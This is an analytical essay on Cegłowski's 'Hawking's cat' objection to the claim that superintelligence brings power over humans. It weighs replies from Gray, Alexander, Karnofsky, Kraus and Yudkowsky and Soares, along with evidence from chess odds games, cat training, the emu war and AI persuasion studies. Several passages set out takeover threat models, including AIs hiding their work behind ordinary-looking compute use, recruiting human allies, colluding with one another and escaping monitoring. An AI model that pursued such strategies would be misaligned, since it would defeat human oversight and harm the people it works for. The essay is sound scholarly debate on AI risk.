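# The argument from Stephen Hawking's cat: does intelligence confer power?

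## What Cegłowski argued and what the cat is meant to show

The argument from Stephen Hawking's cat is an objection to the idea that a machine far more intelligent than people would be able to control them. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made it in a talk at the Web Camp Zagreb conference on 29 October 2016. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). Cegłowski told his audience that Hawking, the physicist, was one of the most brilliant people alive, yet if his cat did not want to get into its carrier, he could do nothing about it. A superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, might have the same trouble with people.

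Cegłowski runs Pinboard, a paid bookmarking service. The Zagreb talk was one of a series he gave between 2013 and 2017 attacking the habits of the technology industry.

### The case he was answering

Cegłowski was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the same main title as the talk. Bostrom writes that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, the fate of humankind would depend on what a superintelligent machine did.

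Cegłowski fairly sets out the reasoning behind this as six premises: thinking minds exist; they arise from ordinary physics; many other kinds of mind are possible, some much cleverer than ours; computers can still become much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at electronic speed; and it would want to improve itself, whatever its goals were. The argument concludes that such a machine would redesign itself repeatedly until it far exceeded human intelligence. It would then persuade people to give it factories, custom DNA or an internet connection, and after that nobody could stop it.

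The cat bears on the last stretch of this story, where cleverness turns into getting one's way. Bostrom has an account of how that would happen. By Cegłowski's summary, he lists six things an AI would have to master to take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a post written for a reading group on the book, gives the use of each:

- intelligence amplification, to raise its own intelligence
- strategising, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
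- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, to create weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, to earn money that it can spend on the takeover

"Would have to master" is a little stronger than Bostrom's position. He allows that an AI with only some of these skills could use them to build others. For example, a machine good at AI research might give itself social skills. He counts a skill as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. Four of the six skills are ways of getting things like a body, an army or money, none of which is on the list itself. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes the premise that the machine has "the cognitive and physical means" to take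 control of people and of everything else on earth that it could use. Cegłowski doubts that having the cognitive means would give the machine the physical ones.

### Inside and outside arguments

Cegłowski sorts his objections into inside-view and outside-view arguments, and he explains the difference with a story. Some people in robes come to your door and tell you that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. You can take the inside view and question them about their evidence. Or you can take the outside view and conclude from the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison that they are a cult, however good their answers are.

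Matthew Gray counts eleven objections of each kind in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. According to the outside ones, the belief makes those who hold it grandiose, works like a religion, and tempts them to behave like the machine they fear. Here Cegłowski also accuses Silicon Valley of using the six skills as a checklist. The cat is one of the inside arguments. It is meant to show that Bostrom's reasoning fails on its merits, so it should be judged separately from the people who worry about AI.

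### Hawking, Einstein and the emus

Written out in steps, the Hawking argument runs as follows.

1. Hawking is vastly more intelligent than his cat.
2. The cat does not want to get into the carrier.
3. Hawking cannot force the cat, and he cannot persuade it either, however much he knows about cats.
4. An early AI would be in a similar position. It would sit on a server with no body, and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted.
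5. If the gap in intelligence is big enough, the AI may be no more able to think like a human than humans are able to think like a cat.
6. So an overwhelming advantage in intelligence is no guarantee that the AI would get its way.

Cegłowski chose Hawking partly as a joke, since Hawking was among the famous people who found the case for AI risk persuasive. He acknowledges that the example may look offensive, or like cheating, because Hawking was almost completely paralysed. He answers that the disability makes the comparison fit, since a new AI would have no body either. Gray's main reply is that the missing body does not matter much, because an AI with an internet connection could hire somebody to fetch the cat.

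The argument raises two worries about the AI, that it would have no way to act on what it knows and that it would not understand people. Gray's paraphrase combines them by describing a Hawking who is not very good at predicting his cat. In Cegłowski's talk, Hawking knows a lot about the cat and can model its behaviour, but he would still fail even if he had spent his whole career studying feline motivation. The distinction matters because the first worry shrinks once the AI acquires money, helpers or a robot, while the second would remain. But the second is weaker on Cegłowski's own telling, because his Hawking understands the cat well enough without being able to think like one.

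Einstein's cat is the same story with an able-bodied owner. Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly and muscular, can grab the cat, but he would then be using "a brute-force solution that has nothing to do with intelligence", and the cat might do pretty well in the fight. Cegłowski concludes that even an AI with a body might struggle to get people to do what it wants. He calls this a stronger version of the argument, and in one way it is, because paralysis can no longer explain the failure. But it also assumes that if Einstein wins by muscle, his win does not count as a win for intelligence.

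The emu example gives the more intelligent side numbers, organisation and weapons. Cegłowski recounts that in the 1930s Australians decided to massacre their emus to help struggling farmers, and sent army units in trucks with machine guns mounted on the back. The emus avoided pitched battles, scattered and disappeared into the landscape. In his mock-heroic version, they won the war and Australia has never recovered. This makes a different point from the Hawking example. Hawking fails because he lacks the means to act, such as a body, money, tools or authority over others, whereas the soldiers fail despite having ample means. Gray answers both later examples, mainly by arguing that rewards can train a cat and that repeated encounters favour the cleverer side.

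### Separating intelligence from power

Others had doubted this step before Cegłowski, including Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had attributed humanity's rise to a comparatively small increase in the size and complexity of the brain. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as a man does to a mouse, but Davis wondered whether the comparison might be more like an elephant to a mouse.

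MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that the assumption, as Davis states it, is too strong to attribute to Bostrom. It adds in parentheses that the assumption is trivial if "intelligence" just means a certain kind of power. Much of the dispute over the cat depends on this second point.

If intelligence means success in achieving one's goals, then "the more intelligent party gets more of what it wants" is true by definition. By that definition, if Hawking cannot get the cat into the carrier, he is no more intelligent than the cat where carriers are concerned, and the first step of Cegłowski's argument is false. The same reasoning would apply to any other genius's failure, so no such example could refute the claim. But the claim would also be useless for predicting what a machine will be able to do, because we would have to see whether the machine got what it wanted before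 we could call it intelligent.

The argument needs definitions of intelligence and power that do not overlap. Intelligence here means the ability to predict what will happen and to find actions that would achieve a goal. Power means the ability to bring about what one wants, including against resistance. A chess champion locked in a cell is as intelligent as before but has lost most of their power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who view AI as a "normal" technology akin to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), use "power" in much the same way, to mean the ability to modify one's environment.

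Cegłowski has reason to complain that the meaning of "intelligence" shifts. In the inside argument just before the cat, he points out that in discussions of AI the word can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, understanding of human behaviour, command of language or correct prediction. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint about Bostrom in detail. According to the post, he sometimes means the ability to do most or all of the thinking that humans do, sometimes a single measurable quantity, and sometimes skill at prediction and planning. The post argues that an AI would be likely to have all six superpowers only if it were intelligent in the broadest of these senses. Planning helps with science or with manipulating people, but both take much more than that.

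This is a fair warning against proving something about planners and then applying it to minds that are good at everything. The objection is weaker if we define a superintelligence from the start as a mind that beats the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including social thinking. That definition gives the mind these skills but leaves open whether a mind with them, and little else, could get its way.

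### Which claim can a cat refute?

Even when intelligence is distinguished from power, "intelligence brings power" can mean two things. The sufficiency claim is that a large enough advantage in intelligence brings control, whatever means one starts with. The weaker, other-things-equal claim is that if two parties have the same means, the more intelligent one tends to get more of what it wants.

A single counterexample can refute the sufficiency claim, because the claim is meant to hold without exception. If the gap between Hawking and his cat is large enough, and Hawking still cannot get the cat into the carrier, then the claim is false. Its defenders can reply that this gap was too small and that a bigger one would be enough. But nobody has observed the bigger gap, so they need some reason to think this, and if they can always name a bigger one, no failure will ever count against them. Cegłowski's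 remark about thinking like a human is a response to this move, because it suggests that a wider gap may make things worse.

The cat does not refute the other-things-equal claim, which describes a tendency and so allows exceptions. Nor does the story test the claim, because Hawking and the cat do not have the same means. A proper test would compare two people in Hawking's situation, with the same wheelchair, voice synthesiser, money and helpers, to see whether the more intelligent one more often got the cat into the carrier in time for the vet. Einstein's case comes closer to such a test, because we can compare him with a less intelligent man of the same build. If the two do equally well, extra intelligence is no help with that task, but it would take a wide range of such tasks to refute the claim. The emus do not test it, since the soldiers had the advantage in both weapons and intelligence.

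Which of the two claims do the people Cegłowski is arguing with hold? Gray is unusually explicit about this. Near the end of his reply for MIRI he lists five propositions and says that he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's arguments if he stopped believing any of them:

1. An agent can become more powerful and be no kinder for it.
2. "Ceteris paribus, more computational ability leads to more power."
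3. An AI can use its computational ability to improve itself, and the gains can build on one another so fast that each doubling takes something more like weeks than years.
4. Developers have a lot of money to gain from building autonomous agents that pursue an assigned objective as far as they can.
5. Human empathy and restraint depend in part on specialised features of the brain, so a general problem solver is easier to build without empathy than with it.

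"Ceteris paribus" is Latin for "other things equal", and the second item on Gray's list is the other-things-equal claim with computational ability in place of intelligence. The list does not include the sufficiency claim, so refuting that claim with the cat example does not refute Gray. But his second item alone does not establish that an AI would take over, because doing somewhat better with the same means falls far short of control. For a takeover, the self-improvement loop must also make the advantage very large, and the AI must then use that advantage to gain means it did not start with.

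The force of the cat example also depends on how strong a claim it is used against. Cegłowski presents Bostrom as arguing that an intelligence explosion is dangerous and, given some modest assumptions, inevitable. Cegłowski concludes only that there is "no guarantee" and that an AI "might struggle", which is enough to counter a claim of inevitability. In the Karlsruhe argument map, however, Bostrom's thesis is only that catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of such an explosion, which someone can still believe while accepting everything Cegłowski says about the cat.

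### The lesson Cegłowski draws

At the end of the talk, Cegłowski returns to the cat as an example to follow: "don't let the geniuses running your industry talk you into anything." The programmers in the audience are now in the cat's position, and the heads of the technology companies are in Hawking's. The advice is sound enough, but it fits awkwardly with the argument. Hawking's cat is safe from persuasion because it does not understand words, while Cegłowski believes that clever talk can sway people. Earlier in the talk he calls himself "an incredibly persuadable person" and describes driving home through Vermont at night, listening to a radio show about UFOs and growing convinced that one was about to abduct him. He also warns that the believers in superintelligence can argue you into the ground.

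The talk has resurfaced several times. In December 2016, Cory Doctorow recommended it on Boing Boing, and it drew 580 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. It drew another 248 there in November 2018. On 1 June 2026 a user posted it there again, and a day later Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* used the cat to illustrate a slightly different point, that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased.

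On Hacker News, one reader called the Einstein version "a hilariously bad argument", since cat owners get their cats into carriers all the time by being smarter than the cat. Another replied that every method the first had named was brute force. The first reader counted working out any method as a use of intelligence, while the second, like Cegłowski, credited intelligence only if the cat went in willingly.

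## Acting without a body or resources

Gray answers the Hawking example by saying that an AI could hire somebody on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to fetch the cat. This answer depends on how much a program can now do with only an internet connection. Trading shares doesn't require a body, and many programs already do it. A program could also open an email account, hire freelancers or permanent staff, phone people using text-to-speech, rent computing power, and copy its own code onto the rented machines.

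Hawking could also have hired help. He could speak through a synthesiser, so he could have asked a nurse or a neighbour to put the cat in the carrier. He is helpless in the story only because Cegłowski leaves these people out. Cegłowski might answer that the neighbour would be using brute force, just as Einstein did. But if power is the ability to bring about what one wants, Hawking would have power over the cat even if someone else lifted it.

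Gray's reply shows that money can replace a body, but it leaves open whether intelligence can replace money. A much less intelligent man with Hawking's income could hire the same neighbour at the same price. Most of the items on Gray's list also require money at the start, since a share trader needs a deposit, cloud companies want payment and employees expect wages. An AI that starts with no money has to get its first funds or its first helper by talking or writing code.

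### Starting from nothing

Scott Alexander (2016), in *Superintelligence FAQ*, considers an objection much like Cegłowski's. Humans as a species dominate lions, but a pack of lions would tear apart a lone human with nothing to build weapons from. A lone superintelligence might do no better among humans. Alexander answers that the AI, unlike the human among lions, would have an entire civilisation of people and machines to manipulate.

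Alexander's example of someone who started with almost nothing is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of the digital currency Bitcoin. Nakamoto posted the design on a cryptography forum, built up a private store of the coins, and became a multibillionaire when other people adopted the currency. Alexander thinks a superintelligent programmer with internet access should be able to do at least this well. That claim is too strong, because most of the many people who have posted clever ideas online made nothing from them, and Nakamoto's fortune depended on strangers deciding that the coins were worth having. But the case does show that a person can go from a forum post to enormous wealth while remaining anonymous.

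Alexander imagines developers keeping an AI off the internet, in an airtight chamber deep in a cave where only trained security experts can talk to it. He argues that it would then be possibly safe but definitely useless, because people would build a superintelligence to use what it comes up with. If its keepers ask for a cancer cure and mass-produce the chemical it describes, they have given it a way to act on millions of people. If they never use its answers, another team may build a second superintelligence and be less careful.

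Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could overpower humanity without being superintelligent, whereas Gray and Alexander mostly have in mind an AI far cleverer than we are. He supposes that in about 2036 a company develops an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely on a computer can do. Training an AI like this takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and something like 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population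 of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people even though they could never touch us.

These copies, however, start with a large company's computers. Karnofsky also asks readers to assume that the AIs would coordinate against humanity, and leaves whether they would do so for later posts. Given both assumptions, having no body does look like a minor handicap. But the copies are no cleverer than the people they defeat. They win through numbers and resources, so someone could agree with everything Cegłowski says about Hawking and still find Karnofsky's scenario alarming.

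### Playing chess without a rook

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use chess to explain how intelligence can make up for a lack of resources. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine you playing former world champion Magnus Carlsen. Even if Carlsen starts without a rook, you will probably lose unless you are a master yourself. The bigger the gap in skill, the more pieces he has to give up to make the game roughly even, so one way to measure an advantage in skill is by how much material it can replace.

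Chess engines now provide a good test of this, because they are much stronger than any human. Volunteers have adapted one of them, Leela Chess Zero, to play with pieces missing. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the results of its three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. When the engine gave up a knight, Nakamura lost 14 to 2 at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. When it gave up a rook, he lost by a closer score, 9.5 to 4.5, though he had expected the bigger handicap to help him more. When it gave up its queen, in a match played even faster, he drew. Another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, won one game, drew seven and lost six against the engine without a knight, according to *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025).

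The queen is harder to do without. In March 2025 Levy Rozman, a chess streamer and international master (one rank below grandmaster), beat the queenless engine 3 to 2 in slightly slower games, according to a forum thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025). But if the human also gives up a knight, very few people can win. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over thirty consecutive blitz games on those terms. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slowest speed on offer. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the highest-rated blitz players in the world, managed it, by 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day.

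Skill can make up for a missing rook, but it makes up for much less when the weaker player has time to think. At an event in Jerusalem in November 2025, 17 humans had ninety minutes each, plus thirty seconds a move, to beat an engine that played without a rook and at blitz speed. The engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against a field with an average rating of 2166, well below the 2500 that a grandmaster needs. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that at this pace a typical international master would break even with the engine when it lacks a rook, and a strong grandmaster when it lacks only a knight. It also puts the difference between the engine's blitz and slow performances at about 600 rating points. Under the standard rating formula, a player 600 points stronger than their opponent should score about 97%.

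The engine had also practised a great deal. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the team trained its specialised networks on between 100,000 and 500,000 games, usually by playing a normal version of Leela against networks that imitate humans. Another developer adds that this lets the engine look for moves that humans are likely to miss. The specialised networks were much stronger than ordinary Leela with its settings adjusted for handicap play. An AI trying to take over the world would not get 100,000 rehearsals, although it could learn a lot about people from their writing and ordinary dealings with them.

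Chess also favours the stronger player in ways that the world may not. Both sides can see the whole board, the rules stay the same, and the human has to play. People up against a dangerous AI might be able to call for help, refuse to deal with it or switch off its computers. An engine playing without a rook also still has fifteen of its sixteen pieces and pawns, which makes it more like Einstein than Hawking. The sufficiency claim fails even in chess, because an engine with only a king cannot give checkmate, however well it plays.

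But the fixed rules of chess also limit the stronger player. An engine can't invent a new piece or take control of its opponent's pieces, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use science and technology that we have not thought of.

### What AI agents can do in 2026

When Gray wrote his reply in January 2017, his AI with an email account and hired help was hypothetical. Companies now sell AI systems that take actions themselves, called agents, and these can do a fair amount of what he described. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts users give them access to. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for people paying $100 a month and extended them on 2 December to those paying $20. Competitors include Meta's Muse assistant and a similar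 product from the startup Instinct.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes mostly modest tasks. A Dot might catch an unexpected rise in your internet bill and look for a better deal, or watch for apartments within your budget. It might also help to organise other people on a small scale, by spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, adds that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. The Blaze's *AI bots are hiring humans now*, a commentary on the dangers of such agents, mentions a tool that goes further, OpenClaw, with which an agent can make phone calls and move money. An agent that can make calls, move money and send email has most of what it would need to get somebody to move a cat.

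Unlike the AI in the takeover story that Cegłowski attacks, Dots don't have to persuade anyone to give them access, because users pay a monthly fee to connect them to their accounts. Karnofsky expected something like this. In his default scenario, people put AIs to work throughout the economy because it is profitable, and so give them most of their means of acting.

So far, though, agents act with resources their users lend them. In the US, Keverenge reports, subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through a payment service called ChatGPT Wallet, and in one of OpenAI's examples the Dot starts a refund request only after the user agrees. These are also a company's descriptions of its own product, so they are better evidence of what people will let an agent do than of how well it does it. They are not evidence that an agent could succeed in acting against its owner's wishes.

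Agents also need somebody to pay for their computing. An OpenAI executive called the abilities of Dots "compute-heavy", and Forlini reports that the company needed cheaper models before it could offer those abilities to more people. This constrains an AI trying to run hundreds of millions of copies of itself, but the constraint is weakening. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much on more challenging everyday tasks as GPT-6 Astra, released earlier the same year.

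### Taking the access away

A sceptic can accept all of this and point out that people who grant access can also withdraw it, just as Hawking's helpers could quit. The user can disconnect the email account, OpenAI can stop running the Dot, and a bank can freeze the card.

Kraus (2025) makes a broader version of this argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Lawfare. A hostile superhuman AI might not end the world, he writes, because "intelligence is not the same as power." In the book, a fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus thinks somebody could have stopped it at each of these steps. Researchers could take it as a warning when an AI starts thinking in a language they can't follow. Companies could guard the files that make up the AI more closely,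 and laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap, fast language models could continuously check an AI's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. Kraus also doubts that an AI could easily invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories even without such defences, especially if it were only moderately superhuman.

All these obstacles depend on people putting them in place and noticing in time that something is wrong. Karnofsky agrees that the ability to switch off servers would hinder hostile AIs, but it doesn't reassure him much. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow. They recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or they make a company's machines look busy with the company's work while using them for something else. The monitoring Kraus suggests targets this kind of deception and would make a secret on that scale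 hard to keep. But the monitors would also be AIs, so the monitoring would help only if they were on our side.

The two sides disagree most on this point. Kraus points out that a superintelligence would face billions of humans and perhaps billions of highly competent AI agents, many of which might want to prevent any single agent from taking over. Unlike Nakamura, who had to face the engine alone, the weaker side could have AI agents of its own.

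In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the other AIs may have no reason to include us. They say it is hard to predict whether there will be several AIs of comparable ability, since one might get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. If there are several, they could make deals among themselves. They might be able to inspect each other's minds to check that a promise is honest, or jointly build a new AI that both trust to represent them. Humans could do neither, and would have little to offer in return. One AI also wouldn't distrust another for robbing us, just as you wouldn't call a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens.

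This is a good answer to anyone who thinks competition between AIs would automatically protect humans. It is less convincing if some of the AIs want what we want, because they would then have their own reason to defend us. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to build such AIs reliably. Kraus thinks it may be easier than they believe, and that even imperfect success might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. Neither view follows from how intelligent the AIs are.

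Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require the human residents to obey the mice's decisions. They predict that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power, and they are surely right. But those humans have hands, and the mice can't switch them off. An AI that depends on other people's accounts and computers would have to end that dependence before it was in the same position.

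## Getting an unwilling creature to comply: cats, emus and people

An AI that works through other people's accounts and computers needs those people to cooperate. Cegłowski uses Einstein's cat and the emus as examples of creatures that won't cooperate. Gray replies that in both cases the cleverer side has better methods than a single show of force.

### Training a cat

In his reply for MIRI, Gray writes that Einstein wouldn't need force if he had time for operant conditioning, which means gradually changing an animal's behaviour by rewarding what you want it to do. Lydia Pratsch, Christina Arhant and colleagues tested almost exactly this in a 2018 experiment on cats living at the University of Veterinary Medicine in Vienna.

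Lombardi's *Study Shows Cat Carrier Training Reduces Stress* describes the seven steps of the training, none much harder for the cat than the one before. The trainer starts with only the bottom half of the carrier and gives the cat food for approaching it, then for putting its front feet in, climbing all the way in, and staying there. Next the trainer adds the top and later the door, and shuts the door for longer and longer while tossing treats through it. The trainer then lifts the carrier and walks a few steps with it. The last three steps take place in a car, first with the engine off, then with it running, then on short drives.

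dvm360's *Carrier Training Cats for Veterinary Visits* gives most of the numbers. All 22 cats first took a ten-minute car ride to a mock clinic for an examination. Half of them then had 28 training sessions over six weeks, at about eight minutes a session, so each cat needed less than four hours in total. The other 11, similar in age, sex and shyness, had no training. When all the cats made the trip again, the trained ones showed less stress than the untrained ones and their examinations took less time. All 11 trained cats accepted treats, compared with four of the others. Panting and hiding disappeared in the trained group, and Lombardi adds that the number of cats resisting the rectal thermometer fell from six to two. The training did not reduce "plaintive mewing" in the car.

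The researchers were studying stress, so their experiment didn't quite test whether Einstein can win. Every cat travelled in a carrier on the first trip, before any training, so the researchers could evidently get an untrained cat into one. They also let a cat move on after six attempts at a step even if it hadn't met the goal, so a cat that reached the later steps may not have mastered the earlier ones. But the experiment shows that a few hours of patient work can make cats much more cooperative without force.

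A leaflet from Vetmeduni, Vienna's veterinary university, advises owners to let the cat set the pace, never to force it, and to go back to an easier step if it won't take part. The cat can refuse at any point, and the training works by giving it a reason to cooperate. Cegłowski is wrong to treat an unwilling cat as a lost cause when its owner can change what it wants.

Force can also make the next attempt harder. According to a 2025 veterinary review, *Tools for the Approach of Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, cats that have had bad experiences with the carrier and the clinic may hide when they see the carrier. Even an owner as intelligent as Einstein, after forcing the cat in once, may have to find it before trying again.

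But conditioning requires the trainer to control the food and the room, so that the cat can't find something better elsewhere. Hawking would need a helper or a machine to throw the treats and lift the carrier. The training takes six weeks, so it can't help if the appointment is this afternoon. Somebody had to work out how cats learn, but the owner only has to follow the leaflet, so Einstein would probably do no better than any other patient person. The method therefore gives humans an advantage over cats but gives the cleverest humans little advantage over other people.

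### The army against the emus

The real 1932 expedition was much smaller than the motorised force Cegłowski describes. It consisted of Major Gwynydd Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery, two other soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition.

About 20,000 emus had moved into the wheat country around Campion in Western Australia, where they ate and trampled crops and broke fences, which let rabbits in. Many of the farmers were First World War veterans who knew what machine guns could do, and they asked the defence minister, Sir George Pearce, to send some.

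The shooting began on 2 November. The first emus were out of range, and when farmers tried to herd them into an ambush, they split into small groups and ran. Two days later the soldiers waited by a dam as more than 1,000 birds approached, but the gun jammed after killing 12 and the rest scattered. Meredith mounted a gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't catch the emus, and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire. By 8 November the soldiers had used 2,500 rounds, and counts of the birds killed ranged from 50 to 500. Newspapers were making fun of the operation by then, and Pearce withdrew the men and guns.

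Cegłowski's story more or less ends there, but the soldiers went back five days later at the farmers' request. By early December they were killing about 100 emus a week. When the army recalled Meredith on 10 December, he reported 986 confirmed kills from 9,860 rounds, a suspiciously neat ten rounds per bird. He also claimed that exactly 2,500 more had died of their wounds, which the historian Greg Beyer thinks is probably very inflated. The confirmed kills amounted to about 5% of the emus.

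Farmers asked for soldiers again in 1934, 1943 and 1948, and the government refused each time. It relied instead on a bounty scheme from 1923. In six months of 1934, people claimed 57,034 bounties, nearly 58 times the number of Meredith's confirmed kills. Farmers also put up more fences to keep the birds out.

Cegłowski is right that less intelligent creatures can frustrate an organised group of humans with modern weapons, as the emus did for about a month. But he treats the failure of one method as the failure of the humans, who had others. The bounty worked by paying many people to shoot emus, so nobody had to outmanoeuvre a whole flock. The farmers wanted to save their wheat, and a fence can do that without killing the birds. The soldiers may also have protected the wheat better than their reputation suggests, since the *Coolgardie Miner*, a local newspaper, reported in 1935 that the machine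 guns had saved what was left of the crop.

This is only modest evidence for the power of intelligence. The bounty was older than the machine-gun plan, so it wasn't a cleverer method that the government invented after learning from its defeat. The government also had far greater resources than the emus, including money and people.

### Rats, mosquitoes and second chances

Gray generalizes from cases like this that "repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party." He gives the example of rats, which people once fought with clubs and cats and now fight with traps, poison and birth control. He thinks we could probably engineer a disease to kill every rat if we weren't worried about its other effects.

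In a 2017 footnote, Gray makes the same point about mosquitoes. Scientists can give male mosquitoes a gene that makes them have only sons, who inherit the gene and also have only sons. If this continued for enough generations, there would be too few females to sustain the population. Gray describes this as a recently developed ability that could drive a species to extinction.

The obvious objection is that rats and mosquitoes are still here, although people have been fighting both for thousands of years. Gray's most impressive examples are things we might be able to do, not things we have done. Rats and mosquitoes can't plan, but they breed so quickly that populations of both have evolved resistance to some of our poisons. Fast breeding is a defence against a cleverer enemy, but humans breed too slowly to rely on it.

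How much power we have over rats depends on what we want from them. A family can usually get rats out of its kitchen, but nobody has come close to eradicating them worldwide. An AI that wanted a particular favour from a few people would face a problem more like clearing the kitchen. Getting rid of all of us would be more like eradicating rats, although we would be more vulnerable than rats because we breed slowly and depend on farms and power stations.

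Gray's rule also assumes that the cleverer side gets more than one try. The emus couldn't disband the army after its first failure, so the soldiers were able to come back. But people who caught an AI making a clumsy attempt to control them might be able to shut it down before it could learn from its failure. If they couldn't, they might at least learn from the attempt themselves, and repeated attempts favour whichever side learns more between them.

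### Does a persuader have to think like its target?

Cegłowski also worried that a superintelligence might be no better at thinking like us than we are at thinking like cats. In the Idle Words text, he calls it "particularly suspect" to assume that any sufficiently smart mind can emulate less intelligent ones, however differently they are built.

Gray replies that people are easier to influence than cats. We are more social, and we often act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. Someone who can only send us text can therefore persuade, hire or blackmail us, none of which works on a cat.

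The Vienna experiment supports Gray's argument here too. The trainers couldn't think like cats either, but it was enough to know that cats like food and to see how each one reacted. To influence a creature, you need to predict a few things it will do, which is much easier than reproducing its thoughts.

Cegłowski is inconsistent about this. A few objections after the one about cats, he suggests that an AI might be too lazy to do much "except use its powers of hyperpersuasion to get us to bring it brownies." He is joking about motivation, and he may be granting the powers only for the sake of argument. But an AI that can persuade people to bring it brownies could presumably persuade one of them to pick up a cat.

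### How persuasive AI is now

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tens of thousands of UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. After conversations averaging nine minutes, their views had moved 9.4 points further than those of a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed with the statement. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

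Giving a model information about the person it was talking to, such as their existing views and why they held them, made it less than half a point more persuasive on average. The most effective of eight strategies was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. These results count against Cegłowski's suggestion that an AI would need to think like a human. They also don't fit very well with the scenario he was attacking, in which, by his account, the AI wins through "devious modeling of what our emotions and intellect are like". The models' claims were less accurate in the most persuasive conditions, where about 30% were wrong, compared with 16% on average.

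These results don't show whether an AI is more persuasive than a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this directly, in experiments with 6,923 people whom AI systems or humans tried to persuade. On political issues, the AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a control conversation. Ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3, even though they had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

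The researchers then looked for the source of the AI's advantage. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent another eight hours practising against it and studying its replies. The slower AI also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

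So the AI seems to have won largely by saying more, with little sign that it said cleverer things. Writing speed is closer to a means of acting, like a strong arm, than to intelligence, the ability to find the right action. The two can't be fully separated, because producing 37 relevant claims in a quarter of an hour takes more than fast typing. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that greater intelligence brings a mysterious power over other minds. It does suggest that an AI can persuade people better than the best humans can without any such power.

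When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

### Someone who is determined to refuse

Cegłowski's cat refuses to get into the carrier, which is different from holding a mild opinion that somebody might shift by 13 points. The closest experiments to this case are the ones that asked people to do something.

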